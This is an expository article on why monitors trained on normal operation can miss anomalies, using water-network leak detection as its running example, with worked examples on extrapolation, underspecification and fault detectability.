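# Why models trained on normal operation fail on anomalies, and why their loss is a poor measure of real-world drift

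## How a model of normal operation is used to raise alarms

Anomaly detection is the search for observations that depart from what is normal for a system, such as those caused by a cracked bearing, a stolen credit card or a burst water main. A common method is to train a model on records of normal operation, use it to predict instrument readings, and raise an alarm when the actual readings differ too much from the predictions. The model is called the predictor, whether it forecasts, fills in or reconstructs the data. The residual is the observed value minus the predicted value. The complete system, called a residual monitor, turns residuals into a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

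Operators train on normal data alone mostly because they have little else. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that labelled anomalies often do not exist, and that those that do exist seldom cover all the ways things can go wrong. A pumping station may have years of logs from normal operation and records of only two burst mains, and the next fault may resemble neither. Machine learning researchers call this kind of training "semi-supervised" or, in older papers, "one-class classification", as *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) notes. Wind-turbine engineers use the term "normal behaviour model" to mean much the same thing, as in *Effect of Time History on Normal Behaviour Modelling Using SCADA Data* (McKinnon, Turnbull and colleagues, 2020).

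### One reading, from gauge to alarm

Water networks are a good example because so little data is available. *Investigating the Suitability of Concept Drift Detection for Detecting Leakages* (Vaquet, Hinder and Hammer, 2024) uses L-Town, a benchmark network that resembles parts of the old town of Limassol in Cyprus. The area studied has 661 nodes, 764 pipes and 29 pressure sensors, each taking a reading every 15 minutes. A real water company often does not know the exact diameter or roughness of its pipes, and few households have smart meters, so the company usually cannot build a faithful physical simulation and has only a few pressure readings to work with.

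In a made-up example, the predictor gives 52.0 metres of water column for one gauge at 03:15 on a Tuesday, and the gauge reads 51.2, so the residual is −0.8. To account for how wrong the predictor usually is, the monitor compares this residual with the normal reference, which is the statistics of the residuals in normal operation. Here their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 0.2. The residual is four standard deviations from the mean, so the score is 4. If the threshold is 3, the monitor raises an alarm.

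Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, write this chain down for industrial control systems. For a plain prediction error it comes to:

ŷₜ = F(Xₜ),  rₜ = yₜ − ŷₜ

sₜ = g(r₁, …, rₜ),  alarm if sₜ > τ

F is the predictor, Xₜ is its input, yₜ is the observed value, g is the rule that turns residuals into a score, and τ is the threshold. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) divides the chain into a model, a scoring function and a thresholding function, which an engineer can swap independently. Treating them separately helps because a fault in one can be mistaken for a fault in another. For example, a system with excellent forecasts still produces useless alarms if its scoring function or threshold was calibrated on an unusually quiet month.

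With many gauges, the scoring rule has to combine their residuals into one score. Shi and colleagues use half the squared Mahalanobis distance, e = ½(r − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(r − μ), where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the residuals r during normal operation. The covariance matters because neighbouring gauges tend to err in the same direction. Suppose the residuals of two gauges have a correlation of 0.9. If both are one standard deviation above their means, e is about 0.5, which is below its normal average of 1 for two gauges. If one is a standard deviation above its mean and the other a standard deviation below, e is 10, even though neither residual is unusual on its own.

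The alarm threshold can be set in several ways. *A Comprehensive Forecasting-Based Framework for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) includes the three-sigma rule, which flags about 0.27% of normal readings if the residuals follow a Gaussian distribution. At that rate, a healthy network of 29 gauges with 96 readings a day each, or 2,784 residuals, would produce seven or eight false alarms a day. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?* (2026) sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the training scores, which leaves one training score in twenty above it. McKinnon and colleagues describe a design for a turbine gearbox that is slower to raise an alarm. It sets the threshold at the largest score from the training period, treats a crossing as only a warning, and triggers an alarm only after continuous warnings.

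A monitor can also average a model's errors over several readings before raising an alarm. The loss is the average penalty for those errors, and *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Zhong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the mean squared residual over a time window as the typical score. The length of the window determines which anomalies the monitor can detect. Suppose a small leak lowers the pressure by 0.3 metres at the earlier gauge, which has a standard deviation of 0.2 and a normal loss of 0.04. Most single readings stay well inside three standard deviations, but the loss over one day rises to 0.13, while chance alone would move it by about 0.006 if the errors are independent. With no leak, a single reading that is off by 2 metres would double the loss for that day but add only about 0.0014 to the loss for the month, which is roughly as much as chance would move it.

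### Forecasters, virtual sensors and reconstructors

The input Xₜ differs from one design to another, and a monitor's blind spots depend on what is in it.

A forecaster predicts the next measurements from past ones. In the water network, it uses everything the sensors measured up to time t to predict the readings at time t+1. The input includes the gauge's own recent readings, so if something went wrong an hour ago, the readings from that hour are included too.

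A virtual sensor estimates one gauge's reading from the other gauges' readings at the same moment. In L-Town, it estimates one pressure from the other 28. It uses no earlier readings, and its input excludes the reading under test. However, a leak can still affect the input, because it can lower the pressure at neighbouring gauges too. Engineers also use virtual sensors to replace the readings of failed gauges.

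A reconstructor takes a whole window of readings, including the values being tested, and outputs the same window. It would be useless if it could simply copy its input, so the usual design, an autoencoder, uses an encoder to compress the window into a short list of numbers (the bottleneck) and a decoder to rebuild the window from that list. A day of L-Town readings is 2,784 numbers, and the list might have 20. The hope is that 20 numbers are enough to describe any normal day but too few to describe an abnormal one.

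The names for these models vary between fields. McKinnon and colleagues use "full signal reconstruction" for a model that predicts a gearbox temperature from six other quantities, including wind speed, power and generator temperature. In the terms used above, this is a virtual sensor. Their other model also takes earlier values of the gearbox temperature as input, so it is part virtual sensor and part forecaster.

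Garg and colleagues distinguish temporal anomalies, where a channel departs from its own history, from cross-channel anomalies, where each channel looks normal but the relation between them does not. If every gauge in the town showed its ordinary midday pressure at three in the morning, a virtual sensor would leave small residuals, because the 29 readings would still fit each other. A forecaster with the two o'clock readings in its input should leave large ones. When two neighbouring gauges each follow a plausible daily curve but no longer move together, the virtual sensor leaves large residuals, because it models only the relation between gauges. A forecaster that covers one gauge at a time leaves small ones, because it has no access to that relation.

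### Anomalies and drift

Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". They formalize this using the probability density of normal data, p(x), and call a point an anomaly when p(x) falls below some small value, so only rarity counts. Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009), in *Anomaly Detection*, add that anomalies are "interesting to the analyst". The formula leaves this out, but it is what matters to whoever has to answer the alarm.

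The support is the region where the same density, p(x), is above zero, which in practice means the region where the training records contain data. If a station's flows ranged from 20 to 80 litres per second during training, a flow of 120 lies outside the support. Data are out-of-distribution when they come from a distribution other than the training distribution, even if they lie within the support. For example, if the station suddenly ran at 79 litres per second all day, its readings would be out-of-distribution but still within the support.

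Drift is a change over time in the distribution that generates the data. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) gives each moment t its own distribution Dₜ. A process has drift if two randomly drawn moments have a positive probability of having different distributions, which the paper shows is equivalent to the data depending statistically on the time of measurement. This definition is so broad that the water pressures in a town drift every morning when people get up. The paper therefore also defines the distribution over a time window, which averages Dₜ across that window. By this measure, two weeks can have the same distribution even if the distributions at three o'clock and eight o'clock always differ.

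Drift is common even when nothing is wrong. Water demand differs between workdays and weekends and between seasons, and operators don't want alarms about these changes. *MORA* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds sensor ageing, maintenance and upgrades to the list of harmless causes. An anomaly can also occur without drift. Suppose thieves open a hydrant about twice a year, every year. The water company wants to know about each theft, but the distribution that produces its data, thefts included, stays the same from year to year. A lasting leak is both an anomaly and drift, which is why Vaquet and colleagues model it as drift.

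Drift and anomalies can be hard to tell apart when they first appear. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) uses the term "drift-anomaly ambiguity" for the transition between an old normal pattern and a new one, when stretches of data have features of both. It also observes that researchers have mostly studied the two problems separately, with traditional anomaly detectors often assuming a stable distribution and drift detectors assuming that anomalies are rare.

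When the data consist of inputs X and a target Y, drift can take two forms. Real drift changes P(Y|X), the way the target depends on the inputs. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) gives the example of a new strain of an illness, after which the same symptoms point to a different diagnosis. Virtual drift changes P(X), the distribution of the inputs, but not P(Y|X), as when a weather model trained on autumn data starts to receive winter data.

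Whether an event counts as real or virtual drift depends on the prediction task. A virtual sensor predicts one gauge's reading, Y, from the readings of the other gauges, X. A leak right beside that gauge changes what it reads for given values of X, so it is real drift. A heat wave that only makes some familiar combinations of pressures more common is virtual drift. For a reconstructor, the input and the target are the same data, so P(Y|X) cannot change and every drift is virtual, including the leak.

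A wrong decision is either a false alarm, raised when nothing of interest has happened, or a miss, where an anomaly or relevant change raises no alarm. What counts as "of interest" depends on the goal. Hinder and colleagues want to detect drift as such, so they count an alarm as false only when there is no drift at all. By their standard, an alarm caused by unusual water demand on a public holiday is correct, but a team looking for leaks would count it as false.

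Unlike both of these errors, ROC-AUC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random anomalous point scores higher than a random normal one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. If two anomalies score 5 and 2 and three normal points score 1, 2 and 3, the anomaly scores higher in four of the six pairs and ties in one, so the ROC-AUC is 4.5/6 = 0.75. A high ROC-AUC does not guarantee sensible alarms. If all normal scores rise to 10 and all anomalous scores to 12 while the threshold stays at 3, the ROC-AUC is 1, but every normal point triggers an alarm.

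### What the method takes for granted

Residual monitoring depends on three assumptions, and the one papers usually state is that the predictor does badly on anomalies. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) calls this the "fundamental assumption" behind reconstruction: normal data are plentiful, so the model learns them well and makes larger errors on anomalies. For forecasters, the same paper assumes that anomalies are harder to predict.

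The model must also keep predicting normal data well. Mou and colleagues find that nearly all current methods assume that "normal patterns learned from the past remain valid at test time". McKinnon and colleagues write that residuals move away from zero for "abnormal conditions (or conditions not captured by the model)", but the size of a residual does not show which of the two caused it.

The error also has to change when a relevant change occurs, and such a change can leave every individual reading ordinary. A slow leak, for example, might only make low night-time pressures somewhat more common, with each of those pressures having also occurred in training. A loss-based detector, which monitors a model's error for signs of drift, will then detect the leak only if the average error shifts. Vaquet and colleagues call the relation between loss and drift "rather loose". The alternative is a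 distribution-based detector, which compares two samples of the data directly and needs no prediction task.

Before switching the monitor on, an operator can check that the predictor handles normal data by computing its loss on a few held-out weeks of normal operation, although this is weak evidence of how it will handle next year's normal data. No such check exists for the claim that it predicts anomalies badly. Training lowers the average error on normal records and validation measures the same error on other normal records, so neither number depends on what the model does with any other data. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) argues similarly that a reconstructor's training objective constrains it on normal samples but doesn't limit what it can reproduce outside them.

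Suppose two models reconstruct the flow at the station, which normally stays between 20 and 80 litres per second. Model A returns its input unchanged, and model B returns the nearest value between 20 and 80. Both have a residual of zero on every normal record, so their training and validation losses are identical, and nothing in the training data favours either model. If a pipe bursts and the flow jumps to 120, model B returns 80, which leaves a residual of 40, but model A returns 120 and leaves no residual.

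The alarm threshold is also set from normal data. Setting it at the 95th percentile gives an expected false alarm rate of about 5%, as long as normal operation does not change, but does not determine how many anomalies are missed. Estimating the miss rate requires examples of anomalies. Vaquet and colleagues had to simulate leaks because real networks do not come with a record of when and where each leak began. A simulation can cover only the faults an engineer thought to include. Those may be most of the faults that matter in a water network, but probably not in a plant with thousands of parts.

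## What a trained model does away from its training data

The two models of the pumping station differ only outside the range of their training data, where training does not constrain them. A model's behaviour there depends on its architecture, its initial weights, and regularisation, which is any penalty or rule that favours some weights over others. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) states that, for any finite training window, infinitely many processes agree inside it to any chosen tolerance and differ by any amount outside it. Its example is the sine function and its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial. The two differ by at most 0.007 between −π and π, but at 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is 11.9.

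Starting values can matter even in a model with two weights. Suppose gauges A, B and C always matched one another in training, and a virtual sensor predicts C as a weighted sum of A and B. Any two weights that add up to 1 have zero training loss. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss. If both weights start at zero, they end at ½ and ½. If they start at 1 and 0, the loss is already zero and they stay there. A slight penalty on the squared weights would bring them close to ½ and ½ from any start. Now suppose B falls from 50 metres to 40 while A and C stay at 50. The model with equal weights predicts 45 for C, a residual of 5 metres, while the model with weights 1 and 0 predicts 50 and has no residual.

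### A straight line through a curve

Suppose y = x², the training inputs are spread evenly over [0, 1], and the model is a straight line. The slope of the least-squares line is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x. Both are 1/12, so the slope is 1. The line passes through the point of averages, (1/2, 1/3), so its equation is y = x − 1/6. Its mean squared error is 4/45 − 1/12 = 1/180, so a typical error is about 0.07.

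At x = 3 the line predicts 2.83. The residual there depends on how the true relation continues past x = 1, where there are no training data:

| True relation beyond x = 1 | True value at x = 3 | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Continues as x² | 9 | 6.17 |
| Follows the tangent, 2x − 1 | 5 | 2.17 |
| Rises with a slope of 11/12 | 2.83 | 0 |

The training loss is 1/180 in all three cases. A better fit does not solve the problem. If the model is x², the training loss is zero, but when the true relation follows the tangent, the model predicts 9 where the true value is 5, an error nearly twice that of the cruder straight-line model.

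### Straight lines and constants

Most results on how neural networks extrapolate concern ReLU networks, in which each hidden unit takes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z). Such a network computes a function made of linear pieces. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) fits small ReLU networks to x² on [−3, 3] and describes how more data improve the placement of the pieces inside that range. The outermost pieces extend indefinitely because there are no data outside the range to produce another bend.

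The same thing happens on [0, 1] if n line segments of equal width join points on the curve. The loss is 1/(30n⁴), the last segment has a slope of 2 − 1/n, and the prediction at x = 3 is 5 − 2/n. With ten segments, the loss is about 1,700 times smaller than that of the single line, but the prediction is 4.8. With a thousand, the prediction is 4.998. As n grows, the prediction approaches 5, while the true value is 9.

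*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves a more general version for networks with one hidden layer and squared loss. The theorem assumes the "neural tangent kernel regime", an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide, its random starting weights have a particular scale, and gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. Along any direction v from the origin, the slope of the network's output approaches a constant β_v as the distance t grows, and it comes within ε of that constant once t is of the order of 1/ε. Any ReLU network has finitely many pieces and must become linear eventually, but the theorem also shows how soon this happens. In experiments with various depths, widths and learning rates, the predictions became almost linear immediately outside the training range, where straight lines fitted to them had an R² above 0.99 (1 is a perfect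 fit).

These networks therefore extrapolate well only when the true function is nearly linear along each ray. In the experiments, they failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They could extrapolate linear functions correctly, and Xu and colleagues proved that they do so with enough data if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when one input had been constant in training or when some inputs had been only positive or only negative. Plant records often have constant inputs. If a valve stayed 40% open all year, the data don't show what happens when someone closes it. Networks built from tanh units extrapolated tanh functions well when the training range was wide enough, but not other functions.

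Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, report something that at first seems incompatible with this. They trained image and text networks on eight datasets and tested them on shifted data, such as blurred photographs, sketches of the same objects, and reviews by different users. They measured the shift by how easily a simple classifier could tell the new data from the old. The larger the shift, the closer the networks' outputs moved to a single constant. That constant was usually near the best prediction one could make without seeing the input:

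f* = argmin_c (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(c, yᵢ)

Here ℓ is the penalty for predicting c when the target is yᵢ, and the sum runs over the N training examples. With squared error, f* is the average of the training targets.

Kang and colleagues trace this to the later layers. Features from shifted inputs overlap less with the directions the weight matrices respond to, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the output depends mostly on the bias terms, which are the same for every input. In the networks they examined, the bias terms alone produced nearly the best constant prediction. Some shifts had the opposite effect. Adversarial images, which an attacker alters to mislead a network, produced larger features and moved the outputs further from the constant. In a network that estimated people's ages from photographs, blurring the images moved the estimates towards the constant, but adding speckled noise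 moved them away from it. The network gave higher ages for the speckled faces, and Kang and colleagues suspect that it mistook uneven texture for wrinkles.

Both findings can hold because they concern different ways of leaving the training data. Xu and colleagues study inputs that grow ever larger in one direction. Kang and colleagues change the content of an image but keep its pixel values in an ordinary range, and their proof covers only inputs of bounded length. Consider the function 2 + 3x₁, which a ReLU network can represent with two hidden units. Suppose that in training x₁ was spread evenly around 0 and a second input, x₂, was always 0. If x₁ rises to 10, the output is 32, and at 20 it is 62. If x₁ stays at 0 and x₂ rises to 10, or to 1,000, the output is still 2, the average target in training, because the weight on x₂ started at zero and training never changed it. The function is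 linear along every ray, but its slope is 3 in the first direction and 0 in the second, so a constant output is consistent with Xu's theorem.

A pump running at twice its usual speed looks more like the case Xu and colleagues studied. An odd combination of readings, each within its normal range, looks more like the one in Kang and colleagues' experiments. However, they tested only images and text, and a water network has far fewer inputs than an image. The residual could be small in either case. If the predictor falls back to an average pressure of 52 metres, a gauge that reads 52 during a fault leaves no residual.

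Guarantees for extrapolation exist, but they require knowledge about the true function. *Into the danger zone* (2026) derives error bounds for polynomials and deep networks that hold for any test distribution on a suitable region, whose size depends on how regular the true function is. An engineer may know from physics that the relation between two pressures is smooth, but a fault may change that relation, and then a guarantee about the old function does not cover the residual. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) reports that extrapolation depends on inductive bias, meaning the preferences built into a model and its training, rather than on how well the model fits familiar data.

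### Many models with the same loss

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models with about the same error on held-out data from the training distribution. The virtual sensor with two interchangeable gauges is a small example.

One example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The early counts determine only that difference. The rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 1.2 and D = 1. The early curves coincide, but the first outbreak peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once and the second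 with about 1.5%. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting started. The model was exactly right in this simulation, so the only difficulty was that the early data fit many pairs of β and D equally well.

Large networks have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, on ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on these. On photographs with altered brightness, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so the variation between copies depended on the kind of shift. Ten copies of a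 model that detects diabetic eye disease also varied more on images from a type of camera not used in the training data than on the standard test set.

An operator could train several copies of a predictor and treat disagreement between them as a warning that the input is unfamiliar. D'Amour and colleagues note that such ensembles have worked well for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. But copies of one architecture can share an inductive bias, so they can agree and still be wrong. For example, many ReLU networks fitted closely to x² on [0, 1] would all predict about 5 at x = 3, and would all be wrong if the curve continued to 9.

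### Does a lower loss on familiar data carry over?

Models with lower error on familiar data may still usually have lower error on shifted data, which would let an operator at least rank predictors by their validation loss. The best evidence for this comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. In many cases the points lay almost exactly on a line. The R² was 0.997 over 1,060 models when the familiar data was CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the shifted data was a newly collected test set of the same kind. For satellite images from later years, it was 0.984 over 162 models.

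The lines are straight only after a probit transform, Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Miller and colleagues explain them with a simple theory. Two classes form round Gaussian clouds, and the shift multiplies the distance between their centres by α, multiplies their spread by γ and moves the centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier that does not depend on that direction,

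Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy)

and the deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs. If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 95% accuracy drops to 87.5% and one with 99% drops to 94.8%. Both lose accuracy, but the better one stays ahead. The slope is a property of the shift, so nobody can work out the drop from familiar data alone.

The theory also predicts when the linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and shifted data should fail. When ordinary Gaussian noise was added to the CIFAR-10 images, the R² was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides for cancer detection, models that were 95% accurate at familiar hospitals had accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new one.

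In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found the opposite relation on the same slides. They repeatedly retrained only the last layer of ten pretrained networks, using different seeds and one to ten passes through the data. Among the retrained versions of nearly every network, accuracy at the new hospital tended to fall as accuracy at the familiar ones rose. The pattern disappeared when they kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, which may be why earlier studies missed it. They also found inverse relations of varying strength in four of five further datasets.

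Their explanation is that some inputs are reliable everywhere and others only in the training data. Suppose a virtual sensor estimates a pressure from two gauges whose errors are independent. Gauge A's error has a variance of 1. Gauge B's has a variance of 0.25 during training, but B ages and the variance later rises to 4. If the model puts weight w on B and 1 − w on A, its loss is (1 − w)² + 0.25w² in training and (1 − w)² + 4w² afterwards:

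| Weight on gauge B | Training loss | Loss after B has aged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 2.60 |

As the weight increases to 0.2, the training loss and the loss after the change both fall. Beyond that, the training loss keeps falling while the loss after the change rises. The model with a weight of 0.8 is the best of the four in training and the worst after the change. The training data single out one model, so this isn't underspecification. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy labels together with irrelevant (nuisance) inputs can also be enough to make the correlation between accuracy before and after a change negative.

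Researchers still dispute how common such reversals are. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that the straight lines are an artefact of benchmarks that leave out the harmful kind of shift, in which a misleading shortcut stops working. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found reversals inside benchmarks where accuracy on familiar and shifted data rises together overall. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 across models. On a subset of 55,000 images, over three quarters of the total, it was −0.60. This low number is partly a result of the method, because they had searched for a subset with a negative correlation. But they tested the subset on models not used in the search, and random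 subsets kept the positive correlation. A favourable average can therefore hide a large group of cases where models that are more accurate on familiar data do worse, though a real deployment need not consist of those cases.

*On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko, 2026) is probably the recent study whose data come closest to industrial records. It used eight large tables of real data, including weather records and flight delays, and tested most of the models on later periods than those in the training data. With smaller training sets, results for the training period and the later one mostly improved together. Past roughly a million rows, they could move in opposite directions. When neural networks were tuned on validation data from the training period, extra rows kept improving results for that period but made them worse for the later one on several tables. The effect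 was milder for LightGBM, a method based on decision trees. Tuning on more recent data generally prevented the decline. A plant operator can similarly validate on the latest weeks instead of on random rows, but those weeks are still normal operation and contain no information about faults.

Validation on other kinds of shift can also help. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) compares ways of choosing among training configurations for CIFAR-10 classifiers. In one run, the configuration that did best on ordinary validation had a 48.9% error on noisy images, while the best available configuration had 13.8%. Choosing by performance on blur, weather effects and digital distortions, none of which is the noise in the test, gave 21.4%. In another run, the ordinary choice was just as good for weather effects.

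For language models, *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) found that the choice of pretraining text determines how a model's loss on one dataset relates to its loss on another, while size and architecture have little effect. This may be because the training text is so broad that most test text lies in or near its support, where the data do constrain the function. Loss can also stop tracking accuracy after a shift. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), perplexity, a measure of loss, correlated closely with performance on familiar data (−0.94), but on shifted data the training checkpoint with the highest accuracy had one of the worst perplexities. A correlation between accuracies is therefore limited evidence about residuals, which measure the size of errors.

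A low error after a shift is not always good for a monitor, since a predictor that extrapolates perfectly through a fault is useless for detecting it. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tests the related question of whether higher accuracy on familiar images makes unfamiliar ones easier to detect. Across 56 image classifiers, detection improved with accuracy up to about 76% accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Above that, accuracy was almost unrelated to detection, which declined very slightly as accuracy rose (−0.08).

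The residual on an unfamiliar input can be large or small, because it depends on both what the plant does there and how the model happens to extrapolate. Training loss measures neither, so it does not indicate whether the residual from a fault will be large or small.

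## How an anomaly can leave no residual

Let a predictor f estimate a target y from inputs x, so that the residual is r = y − f(x). An anomaly adds d_y to the target and d_x to the inputs. The new residual is y + d_y − f(x + d_x), and subtracting the old one gives the change:

Δr = d_y − [f(x + d_x) − f(x)]

The term in brackets is how far the prediction moves because the inputs have changed. If the target moves by the same amount, Δr is zero, however large the anomaly is. The prediction is still accurate because the anomaly preserves the relation between inputs and target that held in the training data.

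Take a virtual sensor that predicts the pressure at one gauge as the average of two neighbours:

| Event | Target | Neighbours | Prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 50 | 50 and 50 | 50 | 0 |
| All three pressures fall | 48 | 48 and 48 | 48 | 0 |
| The target falls further | 47 | 48 and 48 | 48 | −1 |
| One neighbour's gauge reads low | 50 | 48 and 50 | 49 | +1 |
| The neighbours err in opposite directions | 50 | 48 and 52 | 50 | 0 |

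If the residual's normal standard deviation is 0.2 metres, as in the earlier example, the third and fourth events are five standard deviations from normal and raise an alarm, even though the gauge under test is working correctly in the fourth. The second event is twice as large as the residual in the third but produces no residual. Whether a real leak is more like the second event or the third depends on the pipes around it, which is why simulations like those of L-Town are useful.

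Adding more virtual sensors solves part of the problem. If each of the three gauges has its own sensor that averages the other two, the last event in the table leaves residuals of −3 and +3 at the neighbours. But the fall from 50 to 48 still leaves a residual of zero at all three. For any set of linear virtual sensors with weights W, a change d in the readings leaves the residuals unchanged exactly when Wd = d. With these weights, that includes any change that is equal at all three gauges.

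### Fault detectability

Control engineers use the term fault detectability for whether a fault can show up in a residual. *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (Varga, 2017) separates what a monitor can measure (control inputs and outputs) from what it cannot (disturbances, noise and faults). A good residual responds to faults but not to disturbances, such as wind turbulence acting on an aircraft, because otherwise gusts would set off false alarms.

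*Non-linear estimation is easy* (2007) approximates the system near normal operation by a linear one and writes the effect of the faults on the outputs as a matrix with one column per fault. A fault is then detectable if and only if its column is not all zeros, meaning that it influences some output. By this criterion, the equal fall in pressure is detectable, because all three outputs change. If there are unknown disturbances, the fault must also change the outputs in a way that no disturbance could. In a water network, the main disturbance is demand. If high demand lowers all three pressures equally, a residual that is unaffected by demand will also be unaffected by a leak that does the same. A better predictor would not solve this, but household meters would help by making demand a known input.

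A residual needs redundancy. *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (2019) builds its residuals from sets of equations with more equations than unknowns. For example, three equations with two unknowns leave one equation as a check. The three gauges give three readings of one unknown, the common pressure level, so there are two checks. If all three readings fall by the same amount, the estimated level changes but both checks still pass.

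The same result can be stated geometrically. *System representations in subspaces of finite-sample signals* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "image subspace" for the set of input and output signals that the nominal system can produce. The paper's residual is the part of the data outside that subspace, and its length is the distance from the data to the subspace. *S2S-FDD* (2026) gives the length as ‖δ‖ sin θ for a fault δ at an angle θ to the subspace of normal data.

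For the three gauges, the subspace is the line on which all pressures are equal. A leak that lowers them by 3, 2 and 2 metres has a length of 4.12, but its distance from the line, which is the residual, is only 0.82, about a fifth of that length. A single gauge that reads one metre low leaves the same residual. An engineer could not tell from the residuals alone whether to dig up the pipe or replace the gauge.

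*S2S-FDD* also states a positive lower bound on the residual of any fault. That bound cannot hold in general, because a fault inside the subspace has θ = 0 and leaves no residual. *Control theoretically explainable application of autoencoder methods to fault detection* (2022) points out that a fault outside the subspace is detected only if the part outside is large enough to cross the threshold, which depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept.

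### Perfect reconstruction of impossible readings

For a reconstructor, the input and the target are the same data, so d_y = d_x = d and the equation becomes Δr = d − [f(x + d) − f(x)]. An anomaly leaves no residual if the output also changes by d.

The simplest reconstructor is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the k directions in which normal data vary most and discards the rest. Measure each reading as a row of numbers x relative to the mean, and let the columns of V be those k directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The reconstruction is f(x) = xVVᵀ. Bouman and Heskes build on results from the 1980s to show that PCA can reconstruct points at any distance from the training data perfectly. Choose any k numbers c and let a = cVᵀ. Since VᵀV is the identity matrix,

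f(a) = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

so the residual is zero, and nothing limits the size of c. To see that such a point can be far away, start from the projection of a training point x, which is p = xVVᵀ, and move to a = p + cVᵀ. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from x to a is ‖x − p‖² + ‖c‖², which grows without limit. To get far from every training point at once, start at the edge of the projected data and move outwards.

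With the three gauges and k = 1, PCA retains only the direction in which all pressures are equal. If all three gauges read 5,000 metres, it reconstructs the readings exactly.

A linear autoencoder at its optimum does the same thing. Its encoder is VC and its decoder is C⁻¹Vᵀ for some invertible matrix C. Their product is VVᵀ, so the same proof applies.

Bouman and Heskes also give an example with ReLU units. If all the training data lie on a diagonal line, a network with one hidden unit, and a bias that keeps the unit active on every training point, can reconstruct them perfectly. Points further out along the diagonal also keep the unit active, so the network reconstructs them perfectly too. Bouman and Heskes have no general proof for larger networks, but they trained small autoencoders on two-dimensional data and mapped the error. One autoencoder, trained on 100 points from a single Gaussian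 cloud, reconstructed an area well outside the cloud better than much of the cloud itself. Their explanation agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that ReLU networks become linear outside the training range. Outside the simplest cases, the encoder and decoder may not match exactly, so the area of low error does not necessarily extend forever.

Sigmoid units level off for large inputs, which makes distant points hard to reconstruct. But when the training data formed two clusters, a sigmoid network had a strip between them where the reconstruction error was lower than for many normal points. So a model can miss anomalies that lie between two groups of normal data as well as anomalies that lie beyond them.

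In the paper's best-known example, Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder with a two-number bottleneck on the digits 4, 5 and 7 from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They decoded points from across the two-dimensional code space into images, then passed each image through the autoencoder. One image, decoded from a point far from the training digits' codes, had a loss of 0.014. It shared some features with the digits but did not resemble any of them. The lowest loss for a training digit was 8.47, about 600 times higher. A second autoencoder, trained on 0 and 1, reconstructed a blend of the two digits with a loss of 0.022, while the lowest loss for a training digit was 1.61.

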